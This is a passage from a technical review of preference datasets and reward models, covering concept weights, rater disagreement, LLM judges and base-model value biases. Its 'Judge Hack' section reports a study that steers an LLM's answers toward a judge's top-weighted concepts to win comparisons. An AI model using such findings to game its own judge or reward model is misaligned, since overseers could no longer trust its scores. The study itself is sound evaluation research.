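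Fidelity doesn't show whether a detector works on other datasets, because Movva and colleagues measure it only on the dataset that produced the feature. They also measure it only on pairs where the feature is active, so it doesn't measure how many jokes a joke feature misses. An SAE that keeps about four features per pair will miss some jokes whenever the two responses differ more strongly in other ways. This may happen more often with long responses, which can differ in more ways. Using the Reddit SAE on both datasets would remove the differences between runs, but the analyst would still have to check how many of HH-RLHF's jokes it detects.

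## Whether raters differ, or only the responses they were shown

Even with a reliable detector, a concept's fitted weight can differ between two datasets because the raters have different tastes. It can also differ when the raters are the same, because most datasets contain different prompts and responses. An analyst who wants to attribute a changed weight to the raters has to hold the responses fixed, or at least know how they changed.

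### One instruction, two sets of responses

Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment were given the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but Movva and colleagues found very different concepts in the two datasets. Three of the 23 PRISM concepts concern whether the model calls itself an AI or an assistant, and many others concern whether it takes a position on a contested topic or engages with it at all. The largest PRISM effect, 44 percentage points, is for giving an informative answer of several sentences instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging the question. Community Alignment's 31 concepts mostly concern what a response recommends or emphasizes, such as little-known destinations, technology or careful preparation, and none is about refusals or the model describing itself.

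The raters' choices can't have caused this difference, because the SAE learns only from the texts. The raters wrote the prompts, so their topics may have had some influence, but how each project generated its responses probably mattered more. Some of PRISM's 21 models presumably refuse more often than others or begin more answers with "As an AI". Community Alignment used a single model, whose tone and way of refusing probably vary little between replies. These shared features largely cancel when one reply's embedding is subtracted from another's, leaving the values the model had to vary.

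Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found a similar contrast when they trained SAEs on the same two datasets, using vectors from a Llama model. Their PRISM features included long, neutral answers that did what the user asked, while formatting and topic recurred among their Community Alignment features. They also had language models label refusals, disclaimers and similar behaviour, and reported that Community Alignment's paired responses very rarely differed on these.

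### Why mentioning sustainability cost 34 points

Movva and colleagues doubt that the 34-point penalty for emphasizing sustainability in Community Alignment means the raters care little about the environment, since 75% of the dataset's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The response pairs are better evidence against that reading. In one, a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event. One reply suggests a classic black tuxedo, while the other puts sustainability first and recommends renting or buying second-hand. In another pair, one reply tells a beginner who wants to build a website to look for a host that uses renewable energy. The raters rejected the reply that emphasized sustainability in both cases, probably because it had nothing to do with the request.

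The rest of the Community Alignment list supports this explanation. Responses gained 20 points for not emphasizing community, 19 for not emphasizing technology, 14 for avoiding an economic framing and 7 for avoiding a cultural or international one. The model probably worked a theme into its answers because its instructions called for diverse values. The raters probably preferred answers that stuck to the question, since they are unlikely to dislike all of these subjects.

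A weight like this could change sign in another dataset even if the raters stayed the same. Suppose raters give sustainability a weight of 0.5 when the prompt is about the environment and −0.5 when it isn't. If 5% of prompts are about the environment, the fitted weight will be about −0.45. If 80% are, it will be about 0.3. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on Community Alignment might penalize sustainability even where it is relevant. The model could learn the distinction only if its training data contained enough prompts of both kinds.

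### Which comparisons the training data contain

Pukdee and colleagues give a mathematical account of why a reward model may do well on some new responses and badly on others, even if the preferences it is meant to learn stay the same. It depends on a property they call connectivity. Let f and g be two scoring rules that the model could learn, and let Δf be the difference between the scores that f gives to two responses. The connectivity between the training comparisons P and the test responses Q is the smallest value, over all choices of f and g, of

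E_P[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_Q(f − g)

The numerator measures how much the two rules disagree about the training pairs, and the denominator how much they disagree about test responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is therefore low if the training pairs can hardly distinguish two rules that would treat the test responses differently.

Suppose every list in the training data is long and every other response is short. A rule that gives one point for being a list and a rule that gives one point for being long then agree on every training pair, so the numerator is zero. If the test responses include short lists, the rules disagree there and connectivity is zero. Connectivity extends the idea of a measurable preference to combinations of concepts. An analyst can also compute it before collecting any labels.

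Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in a model's score differences, and this bound is inversely proportional to the connectivity. In their simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

They also tested the idea on real preference data. They trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a single existing reward model had relabelled. The margin in the table is the typical size of the learned score differences.

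| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Among the three outside datasets, Reddit has by far the highest connectivity and gives the best accuracy, despite having the smallest margin. Pukdee and colleagues explain that HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general requests. Connectivity doesn't fully explain accuracy, since PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the responses from that of the raters. The test labels came from one source, but each dataset's own raters supplied its training labels, so part of the accuracy gap may reflect what Reddit voters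 and safety annotators wanted.

### How much raters differ within one dataset

Community Alignment records who made each choice, and many of its raters judged enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to study them individually. They gave each rater a their own concept weight:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βₐz + γℓ), where βₐ follows a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ

If τ is zero, all raters weigh the concept equally. To estimate τ, the team fitted a separate regression for each rater and combined the results in a meta-analysis, which subtracts the variation that small samples produce by chance. With 200 pairs, one rater's estimated weight has a standard error of at least about 0.14, so the estimates would scatter by that much even if all raters had the same taste.

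The table shows some of the concepts with the largest and smallest spreads. The last column is the share of raters whose weight would have the opposite sign to the mean, calculated from the normal distribution.

| Concept | Mean β | Spread τ | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
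| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Raters disagree most clearly about prose. It lowers a response's chance of winning more than any other concept in the dataset, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer it to lists. Raters' weights on the food concept also differ in sign, but nearly all are so close to zero that the disagreement hardly matters.

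The 18% may depend on the assumption that raters' weights are normally distributed, since it is close to the 19% that a normal distribution gives. If 44% of raters had a weight of −0.85 on prose and the rest had a weight of zero, the mean and spread would be almost exactly the same, but nobody would prefer prose. The evidence that raters differ in how much they care about lists is therefore stronger than the evidence that a particular share want paragraphs.

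To check the spreads, the team split the raters with at least 200 annotations into two random halves and estimated τ separately in each. Across 31 concepts, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.77, so the concepts that divide one half tend to divide the other too. This correlation doesn't measure how precisely the method can estimate one person's weight.

The spreads may also partly reflect differences between prompts. Raters started their own conversations, so someone who often asks for stories will see pairs in which prose is the sensible choice, and the regression has no term for the prompt. Some raters did judge the same responses, and Verhoeven and colleagues used those shared ratings to estimate how much better one reply was than another. But the regressions behind τ use each rater's own pairs, whether or not anyone else judged them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) explains that PRISM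 assigned one participant to each conversation, so no two raters judged the same item and using that dataset wouldn't avoid the problem.

### Country, education and politics

Movva and colleagues also tested whether weights vary with the traits that raters reported. For each concept, they compared a regression with one weight for everyone against a regression with a separate weight for each group. After correcting for the number of concepts, they found differences on all five traits:

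- Age: prose instead of lists.
- Gender: prose instead of lists, and an emphasis on well-being and relaxation.
- Education: prose instead of lists, practical suggestions, cultural or spiritual reflections, and technology.
- Country: prose without a template, traditional and cautious choices, gradual preparation, sustainability, and technology.
- Politics: cultural or spiritual reflections, sustainability, community, technology, and food.

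Sustainability appears under both country and politics, so its irrelevance to the prompts probably does not fully explain the penalty. Raters with different values may find the same irrelevant advice about recycling more or less annoying.

The published results for these traits are p-values, which measure how surprising a difference would be if the groups had equal weights. They don't measure the size of the difference, and in a dataset this large a small one can be highly significant. The regressions also treat every pair as independent, although each rater contributed many, so a few prolific raters with unusual tastes could make their whole group look different.

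The results for education in Community Alignment could also come from how or when the project recruited people. Verhoeven and colleagues found that almost all of its raters with at most a secondary education came from a second recruitment wave, which the project ran to include more people with less schooling. Reward models did much worse on this group's choices when those choices were not in the training data. The group did not differ from other raters in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed.

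The country results cover only part of the dataset. Movva and colleagues removed conversations that were not in English so that they and their outside experts could read them to check the concepts. This excluded French, Italian and Brazilian raters who wrote in their own languages, and those who remained may resemble the American raters more than their excluded compatriots do. The team acknowledges that some preferences may be specific to a language or culture.

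Even accurate group weights would miss much of the variation between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

### Adjusting one weight to one person

If raters themselves differ, a weight fitted to one person should predict that person's later choices better than the shared weight does. Movva and colleagues tested this with the prose concept. They fitted all the shared weights to raters who had labelled relatively few pairs. For each more prolific rater, they then estimated a personal adjustment to the prose weight from 1 to 16 conversations, and predicted the choices in that person's other conversations. A penalty kept the adjustment near zero unless the conversations gave clear evidence for a larger one.

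The adjustment improved AUC by up to 1.1%, and the gain grew with the number of conversations. With only a few conversations, choosing ones in which the responses differed strongly on prose worked better than choosing at random. The gain is small but statistically significant, and it was measured on raters whose data weren't used to fit the shared weights. The adjustment changed only one weight, for a concept active in 16% of pairs, while LoRe's much larger gain on PRISM came from adjusting a whole set of learned features to each person, so the two figures aren't comparable.

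Movva and colleagues restricted the adjustment because a chatbot that learns someone's politics could trap them in an echo chamber, while one that learns their preferred format carries little risk. They did not test adjusting many concepts at once, because Community Alignment has too few labels per rater.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some apparent differences between raters may be noise. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for candidate pairs, in which the same person had scored very similar material twice, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point slider. The median rater was inconsistent in 56.4% of their own candidate pairs, but across all raters only 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

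Both figures can be correct if raters with few candidate pairs were the least consistent. For example, if nine raters each have one inconsistent pair out of two, and a tenth has 11 out of 82, the median rate is 50% and the pooled rate is 20%. But the pooled rate is hard to reconcile with the published average gap over all candidate pairs, which was 23.7 points. If 80% of the gaps were below 15 points, the other 20% would have to average at least 58, whereas 44 inconsistent cases that the team examined closely averaged 35. The true rate of inconsistency in PRISM is therefore uncertain.

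In each of those 44 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the cases reflected no real preference, as with the greeting, and that 14 reflected a preference the person had formed on the spot. The team selected cases with large gaps, so these counts describe the kinds of inconsistency, not how often it occurs.

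A rater can score inconsistently and still produce consistent preference labels, because a PRISM label comes from comparing replies within one turn of a conversation. If someone gives every reply 20 points more on Tuesday than on Monday, the same reply still scores highest.

When noise does affect choices, it shrinks the fitted concept weights. If a rater picks at random 40% of the time and otherwise has a weight of −0.5 on jokes, the fitted weight will be about −0.3. Two rater pools with the same taste can have different fitted weights if one chooses less carefully, so some of the spread τ in Community Alignment may reflect how careful raters were. But random choices, like a judge's random errors, don't explain changes of sign.

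Noise can also push ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A pool with a larger share of inconsistent raters would look more permissive, and an analyst might mistake this for a difference in values. Developers can't easily screen for inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

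If a dataset doesn't identify its raters, analysts can't separate disagreement from noise. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair that contains a joke. Half of them may always choose the joke and half always reject it, or all of them may be choosing at random. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of raters can produce the same percentages, so no analysis of the percentages can recover the true mixture.

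### What a reward model carries over to new raters

Verhoeven and colleagues studied what a reward model learns that helps it predict people it has never seen. They trained the same small Llama model on 25 random subsets of PRISM and did the same for Community Alignment. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They kept each person's pairs together, so predictions for missing pairs always concerned new raters. They then compared the probability that the models gave to the rater's actual choice in the two situations:

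memorization = average probability when the pair was in training − average probability when it was not

A high value means that the models could predict the choice only after seeing it. To find which kinds of pairs had high values, the team measured 84 properties of each response, added information about the raters and models, and trained a small network to predict the probabilities from the differences within each pair. For new raters, the network explained 52% of the variation in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment.

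In PRISM, the most important factor was which models had written the two responses. The reward models were not given those models' names but evidently detected their styles, and they favoured the styles that raters usually chose. Their predictions for new raters were much worse when a response from a generally popular model lost. This shortcut works for new participants because they chatted with the same 21 models, but it would probably fail on responses from a model with a different style. Concept weights risk the same problem. For example, the principle about conciseness may only have described how Mistral-7b writes.

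The reward models also usually predicted new raters correctly when the chosen response was longer or did what the user asked, but they had to memorize the cases in which people preferred a refusal or a simpler answer. Verhoeven and colleagues trained an SAE on PRISM to find out what the memorized pairs had in common, and found that the chosen responses were often brief, sometimes a single word. A reward model can therefore predict new raters' choices from a few general tendencies, while the exceptions, which may better reflect what a particular person wanted, don't transfer.

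These results are associations, and the estimates for single pairs are noisy because each pair was missing from only five subsets. The conclusions were the same for a larger model from the same family. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on rater groups or response models that are entirely absent from the training data.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

MultiPref comes much closer than PRISM or Community Alignment to isolating the effect of the raters. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of responses, which came from six models. *Whose Gold?* finds that the two groups' majority labels favor opposite responses on 29.8% of items.

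Much of the 29.8% disagreement between experts and crowdworkers could be due to chance, because two raters per group is a very small sample. Suppose the two groups are identical, and on every item each rater independently has a 70% chance of choosing the better response. Both raters in a group will choose it 49% of the time, and both will choose the other one 9% of the time. When both groups are unanimous, they will contradict each other about 26% of the time. The 29.8% is therefore informative only when compared with how often two experts, or two crowdworkers, disagree with each other.

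Raters in MultiPref also disagree on pairs that aren't nearly equal in quality. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that about 39% of the dataset consists of disputed pairs on which at least one of the four raters expressed more than a slight preference. This is evidence against inferring that most disputed pairs are close calls, as one might from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), which treats agreement between annotators as a rough sign of how strong a preference is.

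The experts and the crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order under four of the five scoring rules that *Whose Gold?* tried, despite the reversals on single items. The same happened on MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, where the two groups were the benchmark's authors and experts they had recruited. With six models and thousands of comparisons, disagreements on individual items largely cancel out.

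They might cancel out in concept weights too, since a weight also summarizes many pairs. But identical rankings don't imply identical weights. Experts who cared mainly about accuracy and crowdworkers who cared mainly about formatting would still rank the models in the same order if the more accurate models also formatted their answers better. Fitting the same concepts separately to the experts' and the crowdworkers' labels would show whether the weights differ.

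## Whether different reward models respond to the same concepts

Suppose the raters behind a dataset dislike jokes. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to penalize jokes, or it may learn to penalize something that often appears with them, such as exclamation marks. A second reward model trained on the same pairs may also penalize jokes, but much more or less heavily than the first. Separate experiments test whether a concept found in the labels affects the models trained on them, and whether different models give it a similar weight.

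### Relabelling pairs and retraining

Movva and colleagues' relabelling experiment is the most direct evidence that a concept found in preference labels affects a reward model. Reversing the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs with strong refusals raised a small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%.

The model's accuracy rose as the team reversed more labels. Only the labels had changed, so reversing them must have caused the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a concept weight, which only measures a correlation.

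However, reversing a label both removes a preference and gives the model an example of the opposite one, so the rise in accuracy combines the two effects. The experiment also doesn't show that the model learned "refusal" as a general idea, because a model that learned only to reward common refusal phrases like "I'm sorry, but I can't" might also improve on the test.

Refusal is also unusually easy to test because it has the largest effect of any concept in LMArena and a public benchmark already measures the behaviour it should change. Most concepts have neither advantage. For example, testing whether a reward model trained on Community Alignment penalizes sustainability would require a set of prompts where sustainability is relevant, with agreed right answers.

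Results from one base model can't be assumed to hold for others. Movva and colleagues also trained a larger Llama model on Community Alignment, and it predicted 68.7% of choices correctly, compared with 68.6% for the smaller one. But two models can be equally accurate while getting different pairs right, and both of these belong to the Llama family. A reward model built on Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen might have started with a different tendency to favor or penalize refusals, and training might have changed that tendency by a different amount.

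### One list of concepts, several sources of choices

Calderon and colleagues compared how people, LLM judges and reward models weigh concepts by refitting the regression to the choices of nine LLM judges and two reward models, QRM and Skywork. They kept the pairs and Gemini's readings of them fixed and changed only the labels, so detection and variation were identical for every source of labels. They published the weights side by side for the human labels, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and QRM.

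Depth of knowledge and expertise matter in both human and LLM preferences. Clarity, authority and confidence have large weights for people, while helpfulness ranks high for the LLMs. The sharpest contrast is in accuracy and factuality, which are among GPT-4o's top concepts but have zero weight for the human labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest that forum voters favour expert-sounding answers but are less able to check them.

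That explanation is plausible, but a weight of zero doesn't mean that voters are indifferent to accuracy. The regression's penalty removes small weights, and if accurate answers also tend to sound expert, the regression may assign the effect of both to expertise. This is more likely for people than for GPT-4o because people's choices are noisier (the concepts predict them with 65.5% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for GPT-4o), and noise shrinks every weight, which makes the penalty more likely to remove it. Gemini also scored the answers for accuracy, and its judgments are probably closer to GPT-4o's than to a forum voter's. The order of concepts within each source is therefore safer to compare than the size of a weight across sources.

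The regression on the concept list predicts about 70% of the choices made by the reward models QRM and Skywork, compared with 78–85% for the LLM judges. Either the list or Gemini's readings of it must therefore miss something that raises the reward models' scores. QRM and Skywork also matched only about 58% of the human labels in the eight domains, although they were then the two best reward models of their size on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

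### Writing responses to suit a judge

A concept could have a large weight without influencing the judge, because it may only correlate with something else that does. Calderon and colleagues therefore ran a test they call Judge Hack. They had an LLM answer 50 new questions from each domain normally, then answer them again with instructions to consider the four concepts with the largest weights for a particular judge in that domain. As a control, the LLM wrote a third answer to each question using four concepts chosen at random from those specific to the domain. The judge compared each guided answer with the normal one.

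The table gives the share of comparisons that the guided answer won, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Judge | Writer | Judge's top concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.4% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 68.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.4% | 45.8% |
| QRM | GPT-4o-mini | 55.1% | 44.1% |
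| QRM | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.1% | 36.0% |

The judge's own concepts beat random ones in every row. For QRM the advantage is 11 to 14 points, too large to attribute to chance with 400 questions. But QRM hardly preferred the guided answers to the normal ones. Its 55.1% is only about two standard errors above 50% and misses the team's corrected threshold of p < 0.006, and its 50.1% is effectively even. QRM's advantage therefore comes mostly from random concepts making answers worse, rather than from its top concepts making them better.

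The concepts seem to capture much more of GPT-4o's preferences than of QRM's. When GPT-4o picked a winner between GPT-4o-mini's answers, it picked the one guided by its top concepts 96% of the time. The equivalent figure for QRM is 55%. GPT-4o appears to respond about as weakly as QRM overall because it declared a tie in 60–75% of comparisons, while QRM almost never tied.

Judge Hack doesn't show whether GPT-4o and QRM respond to different concepts. A judge's top concepts are likely to be qualities such as expertise that improve almost any answer, whereas a random concept may be irrelevant to the question. It would be more informative to compare one judge's top concepts with another's. If GPT-4o's top concepts raised QRM's scores as much as QRM's own did, Judge Hack would be measuring general quality.

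### Using human concepts to break ties

In a second test, called Tie Break, Calderon and colleagues transferred concepts from one source to another. LLM judges changed their verdict when the two responses swapped places in 11–32% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. The team fitted concept weights only on the pairs where the verdict stayed the same. For the other pairs, they asked an LLM which response better matched four concepts, and measured how much closer the new verdicts came to the human labels.

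They chose the four concepts in several ways. One was to take the concepts with the largest weights for the judge, and another was to take those with the largest weights for people. A third was to take those whose weights for people most exceeded their weights for the judge. The table averages the gains over five sets of undecided pairs.

| How the LLM resolved the pairs | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
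|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Random concepts | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Its own top concepts | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| People's top concepts | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Concepts people weigh more | 6.2 | 7.1 |

The gains are in percentage points and apply only to the undecided pairs. For example, a gain of 5.2 points on 21% of pairs adds about 1.1 points to accuracy over the whole dataset. The order also differs in some of the five sets. In one, GPT-4o-mini gained more from its own concepts than from people's.

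Even so, the averages support the view that concepts are shared and only their weights change. The LLM could recognize and usefully apply the concepts people cared about, although it gave them less weight when not told to use them. This requires a concept with a clear verbal definition and a judge that can follow instructions. A reward model like QRM only returns a score and can't take a list of concepts as an instruction, so a developer would have to retrain it to change how much weight it gives each concept.

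### Newer judges and one joint autoencoder

All the models in these comparisons date from 2024. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, studied three judges from late 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) but no reward models. They trained a single sparse autoencoder, using the WIMHF design with 32 features, on 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. An LLM could describe 18 of the features well enough to pass a fidelity test. All the judges and human labels share the same features, so differences between their weights can't come from separate autoencoders having learned different concepts.

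| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 70.0% | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| Average agreement with the other judges | 81.9% | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Chose the second response shown | 53.1% | 61.2% | 52.1% |
| AUC of the 32 features | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| AUC of a network trained on the judge's choices | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The judges agree with each other much more than with people. Noise in the human labels may explain some of this gap, since two people might not agree 70% of the time either. All three judges also leaned towards the second response, and a shared position bias makes judges agree for reasons unrelated to concepts.

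The concept weights give a clearer picture of where they differ:

- **Harmful requests.** Fulfilling one instead of refusing had an effect on win rate about six points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude than for people.
- **Personal opinions.** Stating a view without mentioning the limits of being an AI hurt a response with Claude, but not with people or the other two judges.
- **Concreteness.** A focus on concrete structures and measurable processes, as opposed to flexibility and uncertainty, helped with all three judges and hurt with people.
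- **Resilience.** Framing a situation as a chance for growth, instead of focusing on emotions, hurt with everyone, but by at least seven points less with people.

The same features can therefore be used for all four sources, and most of the differences are in how much weight each feature gets. But the features miss much of what drives the judges' choices. Their AUC gain over chance is 35–47% of the gain from a network trained on each judge's choices, and few of that network's own features had a readable description. The judges' high agreement could come largely from things that no concept on the list describes. The list also doesn't rule out other explanations for a single difference. For example, GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did, and Wedgwood and colleagues think differences over harmful requests explain part of this.

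They also compared GPT-5.1 with Reddit voters on legal and academic questions, but the results need checking. GPT-5.1 agreed with the voters only about 30% of the time. Random choice between two options would give 50% agreement, so a rate of 30% implies that GPT-5.1 and the voters had nearly opposite preferences. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched about 64% of labels in eight domains, five of them from Reddit. A processing error may have swapped the voters' labels. If so, the true agreement is about 70%, and every reported voter preference is reversed. However, the voters' reported preference for informal comments on academic questions counts against this explanation, because it fits Movva and colleagues' finding that informal language gained 7 points on Reddit. Still, the two comparisons are poor evidence until someone rules out the error.

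### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Developers usually start a reward model from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and traces of that language model may survive. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for differences among ten public reward models, including ArmoRM and versions of QRM and Skywork. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 words and word fragments for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

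The same developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while the one based on Llama put "freedom" first. The Gemma model ranked slurs and words for violence lowest, while the Llama model's lowest-ranked items were mostly fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The team thinks this is because such words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data. In both models, part of what a developer might describe as a penalty on harmful content is a penalty on merely mentioning a group.

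The effect of the base model is hard to isolate because the ten models also differ in size, developer and training data. In one regression, how close two models were on RewardBench accounted for most of the similarity between their rankings, and sharing a base model added only a little.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that measured values using words psychologists had sorted into agency, such as "success" and "skills", and communion, such as "love" and "friends". Across 54 versions of a question asking for the best thing ever, public reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher than those based on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The order reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard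 deviations.

The same contrast exists in the language models before any reward training. To measure it, the team used a result from the theory of RLHF: one language model can be treated as the outcome of training another to maximize some reward. Up to a constant and a scale factor, that implied reward for a word is log q − log p, where p is the first model's probability of answering with it and q is the second's. Very rare words can have huge ratios, so the team weighted each by how likely the models are to use it:

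score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Suppose Gemma answers "love" 60% of the time and Llama 20%. The score for moving from Gemma to Llama is 0.4 × log(0.2/0.6), or about −0.44. A nonsense word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger ratio, but its score is almost zero. In the actual comparison of two small models, "freedom" had the highest score in the vocabulary, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

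The team then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap in values narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. They then varied the amount of data from a second dataset and estimated that closing the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The choice of dataset made little difference. Even 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between either model and one based on Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did. Two public reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their developer had used a training method designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

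These results rule out the simplest form of the idea that preference data alone determine a reward model's weights, but they don't show how large the differences are on ordinary responses. Reward models learn from answers of several sentences or more, and a one-word reply to an abstract question is very different from anything in their training data. Movva and colleagues also object that it is unclear how the findings extend to realistic prompts. Christian and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which longer answers gave similar patterns, but those answers came from an automated search for high scores rather than from a chatbot.

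The base model probably matters most for concepts on which the training pairs seldom differ. Thousands of LMArena pairs contain a refusal, so almost any model can learn from the labels how voters judged refusals. Few pairs differ in whether an answer values freedom over love, so a reward model may keep its base model's leaning there. If this is right, reward models built on different base models but trained on the same data should agree on concepts on which many pairs differ and diverge on the rest. None of these studies tested this, which would require comparing concept weights across base models trained on identical pairs.

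### Named scores that depend on the test data

Some reward models have built-in concepts that might be compared directly. ArmoRM computes 19 named scores for each response before combining them. An informal audit posted online in 2026 checked how often each score was higher for the response that raters had chosen. A score passed if this happened in at least 65% of pairs and the difference was clear and statistically significant. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, only the readability score passed. Seventeen scores passed on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset with separate human ratings for five qualities.

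According to the audit, whether a named score is meaningful depends on the combination of model and test data. The audit's best evidence comes from HelpSteer2, which made it possible to select pairs that differed mainly in one quality.

| Score | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, overall quality | HelpSteer2, that quality only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
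| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The verbosity score nearly always identified the wordier response when verbosity was the main difference, but it was usually lower for the response that HH-RLHF's raters had chosen. A score can measure verbosity well and still fail to predict choices, because raters may not want a wordy answer. The HH-RLHF test depends on both how well a score detects a concept and how raters weigh that concept, while the last column tests only detection.

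The headline counts are less reliable. Four of the five overall figures for HelpSteer2 are below 65%, so 18 scores can't have passed under the audit's own rule. On HH-RLHF, a score can miss the 65% threshold and still be above chance. The 59.9% for truthfulness, measured on 800 pairs, is more than five standard errors above 50%. The threshold is demanding for such noisy labels, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

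Noise can't explain the whole result, because random errors pull accuracy towards 50%, and the scores for complexity and verbosity were far below that. The choice of pairs is a likelier reason, since the audit used the first 800 instead of a random sample. HH-RLHF contains one part in which workers judged helpfulness and another in which they judged harm. If most of the 800 came from the second part, workers would often have preferred a short refusal to a longer, more helpful reply. But the safety score should then have predicted their choices well, and its accuracy was only 52.0%.

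The recovery on HelpSteer2 is also less surprising because ArmoRM's developers trained five of its scores on an earlier version of that dataset. Some names in the audit, such as "engagement" and "harmlessness", do not match the developers' list, so the audit may have attached names to the wrong scores.

The audit also found that many of the scores move together. Across 1,600 responses, the rank correlation between the helpfulness and correctness scores was 0.94. In 200 pairs selected to differ mainly in helpfulness, the more helpful response got the higher safety score 71% of the time and the higher helpfulness score 67% of the time. With so few pairs, that difference could be chance. When scores within one model are this hard to tell apart, finding a score with the same name in another model is weak evidence that both models respond to the same concept.

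## How to test whether concepts transfer

A transfer test has to reuse each concept's detector unchanged, because the concept's name alone is not enough. In the test below, the source is the dataset that supplies the concepts, and the target is the dataset, rater pool or reward model on which the analyst tries them.

### Freezing the detectors

The analyst first extracts concepts from the source and fixes everything that could later be adjusted: the detectors, their verbal descriptions, the prompt and version of any LLM judge, the weights, and the standard deviation that scales each reading. The standard deviation is included because the size of a weight depends on it.

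The analyst then repeats the fidelity check on target pairs. Movva and colleagues used 300 pairs per feature, which is too few for comparing two datasets. Suppose a joke feature correlates at 0.33 with the judge's readings on Reddit and at 0.20 on HH-RLHF. With 300 pairs from each, the difference of 0.13 has a standard error of about 0.075, so it could easily be due to chance. Using 1,000 pairs from each reduces the standard error to about 0.04. The sample should include pairs in which the feature is inactive, because those can contain jokes it missed. People should also check some of the judge's readings in both datasets, because a judge may recognize a chatbot's jokes better than a forum user's.

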